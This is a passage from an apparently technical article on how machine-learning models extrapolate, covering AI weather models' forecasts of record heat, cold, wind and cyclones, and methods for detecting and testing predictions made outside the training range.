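FuXi's forecasts fit this explanation. The range of possible outcomes widens with lead time, so a mean forecast should reach fewer extremes at longer lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted the predicted records in 2020 on a coarser grid. As the lead time grew from two to ten days, FuXi's count fell from 4,616 to 1,158 for heat, from 694 to 19 for cold, and from 1,096 to 38 for wind. A fixed cap alone would not produce such a fall. But Pangu-Weather's count for wind rose slightly.

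The counts also rule out a hard cap at the local training maximum. GraphCast's two-day forecasts included 3,888 values above the local heat records of 1979–2019, and about three quarters of these were correct according to ERA5. But the forecasts included only about half as many heat records as occurred, which fits either a soft cap or a forecast of the mean.

Selection does not fully explain why HRES has smaller errors on records than the AI models, because it affects HRES too. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, not a forecast of the mean, so it is like the random draw in the example. That draw averages 40 on days that reach 44, so its average error there is also −4, and its typical error is larger than that of the mean forecast. If HRES had the same information as the AI models and no bias of its own, its errors on selected hot days would be at least as large as theirs. Something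 else must make them smaller, such as better information about the next few days, a tendency to forecast more extreme weather, or the data used to measure the errors.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

Zhang and colleagues followed a common practice in their main comparison. They measured the AI models' errors against ERA5, but HRES's errors against HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Each model thus had a reference that resembled its own idea of the climate. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the records that ERA5 showed for 2020 and measured every model's two-day forecasts against both references. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors of HRES and GraphCast:

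| Records in ERA5 | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES-fc0 | GraphCast, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, which model does better depends on the reference they are measured against. HRES looks much better when each model is measured against its own reference (0.87 for heat, versus 1.42 for GraphCast), but GraphCast would do better if both were measured against ERA5.

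HRES's error is slightly lower on heat records (0.87) than on all days (0.96), probably because the records were selected using ERA5 but the error was measured against HRES-fc0. A day that is unusually hot in ERA5 is often less extreme in HRES-fc0. When the records were also selected using HRES-fc0, HRES's error on them rose to 1.16.

The two datasets, neither of which is a direct measurement, often disagree about which days broke a record. In 2020, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records on the coarser grid and HRES-fc0 had 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both. For wind, HRES did better against both datasets, so the wind results support Zhang and colleagues more strongly than the temperature results do.

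Even that result weakens when the cases are chosen differently. When Van Velthoven and colleagues considered only cases where both HRES and a given AI model predicted a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error measured against ERA5, and the results measured against HRES-fc0 were mixed. Zhang and colleagues had earlier run a similar check with the operational version of GraphCast, and HRES did better.

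### Scoring a range of outcomes

A forecaster can avoid the problems of a single-number forecast by issuing an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes. If 20 of an ensemble's 50 outcomes exceed the record, the forecast probability of a new record is 40%.

Scoring such forecasts only on days when a record fell would reward exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. In the example with a record of 41, the true probability is 0.4. On record days alone, a forecaster who gives that probability scores 0.36, and one who always gives a record a probability of 1 scores a perfect 0. Over all days, the first averages 0.24 and the second 0.60. The Brier score is proper, meaning that honest probabilities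 give the best average result, only when it includes the days without a record.

The Brier score does not depend on how far the temperature exceeds the record, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does. The CRPS is the average distance between the ensemble members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members. Engression's training loss uses the same formula.

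To focus the score on records, Van Velthoven and colleagues raise every value below the record to the record, in both the forecast and the outcome. With a record of 41, the five possible outcomes become 41, 41, 41, 42 and 44. A forecast that gives them equal probability scores 1.64 if the temperature reaches 44 and 0.24 if it stays below the record. A forecast that rules out a new record scores 3 and 0 in the same two cases. Averaged over all five outcomes, the first forecast scores 0.56 and the second 0.80. Lower scores are better, so the forecast that gives the true probabilities does better.

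### How the AI ensembles did

Van Velthoven and colleagues used these scores to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS. The AI ensembles were ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. The test covered land in 2022, and the records were those of 1979–2021 in ERA5. The researchers also moved the threshold beyond the record, in steps based on how much the most extreme value for that month and place usually varies from year to year. The table shows their results for two-day forecasts, with ERA5 as the reference and CRPS restricted to values beyond the threshold:

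| | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases beyond the record | 5,129 | 1,665 | 2,971 |
| Cases more than two standard deviations beyond it | 28 | 203 | 200 |
| AI improvement over IFS-ENS, at the record | 18% to 34% | 34% to 41% | 16% to 19% for three models, −29% for GenCast-mini |
| AI improvement, two standard deviations beyond | 55% to 62% | 20% to 42% | positive for three models, −37% for GenCast-mini |

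All the advantages were smaller in longer-range forecasts. For heat at the record, the improvement in ten-day forecasts was only 2% to 10%. At the most extreme wind threshold, the ten-day forecasts from U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than those from IFS-ENS, while ArchesWeatherGen still did better than IFS-ENS.

The improvement for extreme heat is the largest number in the table, but it is the least informative about how well a model predicts such heat. Only 28 cases passed the extreme-heat threshold, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from days below the threshold. IFS-ENS predicted extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so an AI model could gain a lot by raising fewer false alarms. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can predict record heat when it occurs. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary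 CRPS was 18% worse than that of IFS-ENS.

The cold results are better evidence of that. At the same depth, all four AI ensembles reduced the errors on cold extremes that happened. WeatherNext 2's average error on them, measured with the restricted CRPS, was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for IFS-ENS.

These models had no hard cap at the local training maximum. GenCast-mini, trained on ERA5 data up to 2018, predicted heat more than two standard deviations beyond the 1979–2021 record about 2.5 times as often as it happened.

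The choice of reference matters for ensembles too. When forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the heat record, although their results improved at deeper thresholds. WeatherNext 2 had also trained on HRES-fc0, and against that reference its average score for all temperatures was 31% better than IFS-ENS's. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that part of the AI models' advantage against ERA5 may arise because IFS-ENS has a slightly different climate from the dataset used to define the records.

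### Two more tests: heat and cyclones

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for heat in the same month. It used a finer grid, records from 1979 to 2017, and mainly HRES-fc0 as the reference. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24% better for WeatherNext 2 than for the ECMWF ensemble, and 21% better for an operational version of GenCast.

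They also counted how often a new record exceeded the forecasts of every ensemble member. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with the ECMWF ensemble, depending on the lead time, but only 9% to 17% with WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the ECMWF figure to between 9% and 16%. Much of the physics-based ensemble's error therefore came from a range that was too narrow or too cool, which forecasters can correct. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its overall scores for extremes were still worse than those of the AI models.

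In this study, the ECMWF ensemble predicted about two thirds as many heat records as occurred, but in the other study it greatly overpredicted the most extreme heat. The studies used different references, grids and thresholds, so both results can be correct.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models still did better on records, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Half of the station records exceeded every member of its ensemble, compared with over 60% for the ECMWF ensemble.

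Wessel and colleagues think a main reason earlier studies favoured HRES is that those studies compared a mean forecast with a single physical run. On record days, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more than 80% of cases. A random member of a roughly symmetrical ensemble would be above the average only about half the time, even on record days, so HRES must differ from the ensemble in some way besides being a single run, perhaps because of its higher resolution. Wessel and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out limits to how far AI models can extrapolate.

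Strong wind is still a weakness of AI weather models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while IFS-ENS was closer to the reference.

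Averaging can't explain this, because the researchers took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging. The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds, and the AI models' storms resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on HRES-fc0. A model that learned from weak versions of strong storms could produce weak storms even if it had no trouble extrapolating. Within their weaker range, FGN and GenCast also came close to the relation between wind and pressure in HRES-fc0, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88.

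### A local record may not be new to the model

The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but the training data of a global weather model include many days that hot in other countries. Although the combination of temperature and location was new, Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions the model was trained on elsewhere. FourCastNet's transfer between oceans and the Dubai forecasts both suggest that networks can use patterns from other places. Van Velthoven and colleagues also note that an atmospheric state can be unlike the training data without breaking any record.

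A record-breaking output can also follow from an input inside the support, since the weather two days before a heat record may be quite ordinary. Even in an unchanging climate, some new maxima occur by chance, like a river flood that exceeds the previous fifty. They are outside the sampled range but inside the support. Zhang and colleagues define extrapolation by the range of each variable, so their test includes many such cases. Global warming makes new records more likely and can also move the weather into conditions that the old climate never produced.

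Removing the strong cyclones created a much larger gap. The restricted training data contained no tropical storm below 988 hPa anywhere in the world, so the model had no similar storms to learn from, and its forecasts failed. This is the strongest evidence of a limit near the edge of the training data. It comes from a single deterministic model, although Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limit because they learn in a similar way. Testing only on extreme outcomes can't explain the failure, because the networks trained with strong cyclones forecast the same 20 storms well.

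The October comparisons did not repeat this experiment with ensembles. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, generates possible rainfall sequences from the first hours of a storm in southeast Texas. They removed from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated many storms in the excluded range. For a typical removed storm, about a third of the generated versions matched both its duration and its peak rainfall to within a factor of 1.25.

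This doesn't necessarily contradict the cyclone result, because StormGen had an easier task. It was given the start of the real storm and a request for an extreme one, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that the storm would become extreme. The storms excluded from StormGen's training were also extreme in their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include long storms and intense ones separately.

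## How to detect and test extrapolation before relying on a prediction

Sun and colleagues exposed FourCastNet's weakness by removing strong cyclones from the training data and then testing the model on them. Anyone with a dataset can run a smaller version of this experiment. The standard test instead holds out a random part of the data, trains on the rest and measures the error on the held-out part, so nearly all the test points have training points on both sides.

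In the running example, the first column of predictions below shows what three methods predict at x = 5 when we hold out that point. For the second column, we train only on x = 0 to 7 and predict at x = 10. For the last column, we train on all eleven points.

| Method | x = 5, trained on the other ten | x = 10, trained on 0 to 7 | x = 15, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 10 | 20 | 30 |
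| Two nearest neighbours | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 10 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| True output | 10 | 20 | not in the data |

All three methods are exactly right at x = 5, so testing there does not measure their accuracy at x = 15, where their predictions differ by up to 20. A random split sometimes removes an endpoint, but a sample of 1,000 points has only two, and each usually has a close neighbour.

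### Holding out an edge, a cluster or the highest outputs

The middle column shows what a random split misses. Garcia and Naets (2025), in *Beyond Limits*, use this kind of test to choose between models. Their leave-boundary-out method holds out the boundary of the training data because a model's settings matter more there. For example, models using two and four nearest neighbours both predict 10 at x = 5, but when trained on data from 0 to 7, they predict 13 and 11 at x = 10.

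Garcia and Naets tested the method on synthetic data and four engineering problems. Compared with a typical split, it consistently improved extrapolation but lost some accuracy inside the training range. It usually selected simpler models. It also narrowed the gap between methods with distance-based kernels and methods that fit trends. This may be because the edge test favours longer length scales, which delay a Gaussian process's return to its prior mean.

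Once we have used an edge of the data to choose a model, that edge no longer gives a fair estimate of the model's error. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), a study of how long fusion devices retain their heat, therefore uses two edges. The researchers choose settings on an inner edge of the training data and use the outer edge only to report the final error. With the eleven points, we could train on 0 to 5, choose settings on 6 and 7, and report the error on 8 to 10.

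Data with many input variables may have no obvious edge. One alternative is to group similar examples into clusters and hold out a whole cluster. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark by Omee and others that did this with crystal structures. On some of its splits, leading graph neural networks had errors up to five times as large as on the standard test. However, holding out a cluster from the middle of the data only tests whether a model can fill a gap.

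Another option is to hold out the highest outputs, as Cheng and colleagues did with school word problems. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (2024) does the same with materials, sorted by the property to be predicted. This quickly exposes any method that averages training outputs. But a high output need not come from an unusual input, since the function may peak in the middle of the input range. And if the outputs are noisy, even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low for the highest ones.

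### Many "out-of-distribution" tests are inside the training region

Researchers often hold out a category, such as all materials containing magnesium, and call the result an out-of-distribution test. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Most of their analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

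The models did surprisingly well when the researchers left out one element at a time from a large database. A graph neural network had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and boosted trees did for 68%. Boosted trees cannot continue a trend, so their success suggests that most of these tests did not require continuing one.

To check whether each test material fell inside the training region, Li and colleagues compressed each model's representation of the materials to a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of the training data around every test material. They counted a material as inside if this density was above a fixed threshold.

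| Held-out materials | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |
| Oxygen | 13% |

For oxygen, R² was above 0.9 on the few materials inside the region and close to 0 on the rest. Earlier work had presented success on the test with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models.

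The result depends on how the inputs describe an element. If each element has its own yes/no input, a magnesium compound is outside the support, because the magnesium input was never "yes" in training. But most of the models received properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, and magnesium's values lie among those of other elements. These properties bring magnesium into the training range, much as sine and cosine features do for a distant x.

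More training data helped with the easy tests but not the hard ones. As the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, the error on the held-out hydrogen compounds increased fivefold. This is evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things. The percentages are rough because they depend on a chosen threshold and on a two-dimensional map, which distorts distances. Li and colleagues also found that low density did not always mean a large error.

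### Checking a single query

A user also needs to know whether a query is outside the training data, which isn't always obvious, even with one input. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest on inputs from −5 to 5, then asked how much the prediction changes if x increases by 1. For every starting point above 4, the answer depends on a prediction outside the training range.

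King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, made the convex-hull test practical for many inputs. Computing the hull itself is hopeless, because the number of its faces can grow like n^(k/2) for n points and k variables. They instead ask whether any weights satisfy

w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ = query, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + ... + wₙ = 1

This is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve in seconds. At x = 15 no such weights exist.

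One study applied the test to a political science dataset on democracy. The hypothetical case in which Poland became an autocracy in 1990 fell inside the convex hull of the data, but the same hypothetical for Canada in 1996 fell outside it. When the researchers switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases fell inside. Predictions for most of these cases would therefore have depended heavily on the choice of model.

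The hull test misses empty regions inside the hull, such as the unseen quarters in Johansson and colleagues' square, and with hundreds of inputs it flags almost every new point as extrapolation. King and Zeng knew that the hull differs from the support, but considered the support too hard to estimate with more than a few variables.

They also recommend measuring how far the query is from the training data. For each variable, they divide the difference between the query and a training point by the variable's range, then average the results across variables. As a rule of thumb, they calculate the share of training points that are closer to the query than roughly the average distance between two training points. In the running example, that average is 0.4, and the nearest training point is 0.5 away from x = 15, so none of the data counts as close.

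Distance from the data matters because it limits how much well-fitting models can disagree. If two models agree at a point in the data and their slopes are at most L₁ and L₂ in size, then at distance d from that point they differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)d. This is an upper limit, so models can still agree far from the data.

A query can also be far from the training data in a variable that does not matter. Suppose we add a second input to the running example, the serial number of the measuring device, which has no effect on y. A query with x = 5 and a very high serial number is far from all the data but easy to answer. A dissimilarity index documented on R-universe, a site for statistical software, addresses this by weighting variables by their importance to the model. But that importance comes from the training data, so a variable that hardly varied there will seem unimportant even if it has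 a large effect outside the training range.

A detector that measures distances inside a neural network can miss extrapolation, because the same saturation that flattens predictions can make distant inputs look alike. For example, a saturated tanh unit gives almost the same value at x = 10 and x = 15, so a detector that uses only such units would barely distinguish the two inputs.

Yu and colleagues tested 15 detectors on the internal features of graph neural networks for materials. Most measured distance or density. They scored each detector by the probability that it rated a random held-out material as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.531 over 264 settings.

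Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers scored only 0.543 on average, although some came close to 1. If a classifier succeeds where the detectors fail, the features contain a signal that the detectors miss. If both fail, the network may have discarded the difference. The classifier needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs, so it can compare a batch of queries with the training set but can't flag the first unusual query. It can also succeed by using a difference that doesn't affect the output.

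These scores may understate how well the detectors work. The held-out groups were categories such as oxides and cubic crystals, and Li and colleagues had found that categories based on crystal symmetry were especially easy for models. The networks predicted the held-out group worse than familiar materials in only 153 of the 264 settings. Within those settings, the distance and density detectors did better as the gap in error grew. Still, skipping predictions for the materials that a detector rated most unusual achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over skipping them at random.

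Pfister and Bühlmann use their derivative bounds to build a score that reflects the function as well as the inputs:

S(x) = (upper bound − lower bound) / standard deviation of the noise

A score of 0 means the assumption allows only one answer. A score above 1 means the uncertainty from extrapolation is larger than the noise, and they advise caution. If the slopes in the training data run from 1 to 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the score is 1 at x = 11 and 5 at x = 15. The device's serial number doesn't affect the score, because the function doesn't change with it. But the score is only as good as the assumption behind the bounds, and for the rounded bucket it would be practically 0 at x = 15.

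### Why intervals and ensembles can give false confidence

Conformal prediction puts an interval around the output of any predictor. In its simplest form, it measures the predictor's errors on held-out calibration points, finds a size that about 90% of them do not exceed, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. If the calibration points and the query come from the same distribution, the interval contains the true output at least 90% of the time on average.

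*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not cover queries outside the support of the calibration data. If a tree predicts 19 in its last leaf and its calibration errors are never larger than 1, the interval is 18 to 20 at both x = 15 and x = 15,000. The tree-based methods' intervals in the building benchmark failed this way.

Coverage can also fall sharply under less clear-cut shifts. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. A random forest's prediction sets contained the correct answer for 96.7% of test patients from the original dataset, but for only about 21% of patients from another dataset. The two groups' inputs may have overlapped, so a failure this large may not require disjoint support.

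*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration error by the density ratio. The query also gets a weight, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error because the query's error is unknown. With 99 calibration points and a query, all of weight 1, the infinite error has 1% of the total weight, so a 90% interval is finite. If the query's weight is above 11, the infinite error has more than 10% of the total, so the interval is infinite.

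When the supports are disjoint, the density ratio doesn't exist, so the theorem doesn't apply. If we use the method anyway, with weight 0 for every calibration point and any positive weight for the query, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity, which is certain to contain the answer but useless.

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) instead widens the intervals as a query moves away from the training support. In its experiments, coverage stayed roughly constant with distance. But the rate of widening is an assumption about extrapolation. An interval that starts at 20 at the edge and widens by 1 in each direction per unit of x is 15 to 25 at x = 15, which excludes 30. Widening by 2 gives 10 to 30, which just includes it.

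To estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, the user trains several models and treats a wide spread in their predictions as a warning. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that this method doesn't compare new inputs with the training inputs. Models that have learned similar solutions will agree even when they are all wrong. For example, three trees whose last splits are at 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 predict 18, 19 and 20 at x = 15. These predictions differ by at most 2, but all are at least 10 too low if the line continues.

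Neural networks in an ensemble can also share an upper limit on their predictions. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) found that a type of recurrent network used to predict river flow has a theoretical prediction limit, which was well below the highest flows in its training data. An ensemble of such networks could agree closely on a flood forecast just because every member had reached its limit.

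Disagreement between ensemble members is more informative when the members extrapolate in different ways. Repeated training runs of the two-unit ReLU network, for example, would reveal the uncertainty at x = 15. Combining different kinds of model helps for the same reason. The three methods in the first table predict 30, 19 and 10. King and Zeng warn that such comparisons cover only the models someone thought to try.

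### A held-out edge tests only as far as that edge

A straight line trained on x = 0 to 7 predicts the outputs at 8, 9 and 10 perfectly whether the true output is 2x everywhere or the water level in a bucket, which rises as 2x until the bucket is full at x = 10. The test shows that the line holds for three units past the training range. It doesn't show whether the line holds at x = 15, which is five units past the last test point, and for the bucket it would not.

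The value of a successful edge test depends on what changes at the edge. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) held out the highest settings in two fluid problems. In the first, a rotating wafer drives a thin film of liquid, and faster rotation mainly rescales the flow. In the second, a faster stream past an obstacle changes the dynamics of its wake. A model could pass the first test by learning to rescale the flow, but that would not prepare it for the second. Direction also matters. The tokamak study describes its inner edge as a calibration for one known direction, so that test gives no assurance about other directions.

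Repeating the test with different cuts shows how quickly the error grows, but the error may not keep growing at that rate. For two nearest neighbours, the error at a distance d past the last training point is 2d + 1 wherever we cut the eleven points. At x = 15, where d = 5, this gives 11, which is correct if the line continues, but the error is only 1 if the bucket is full.
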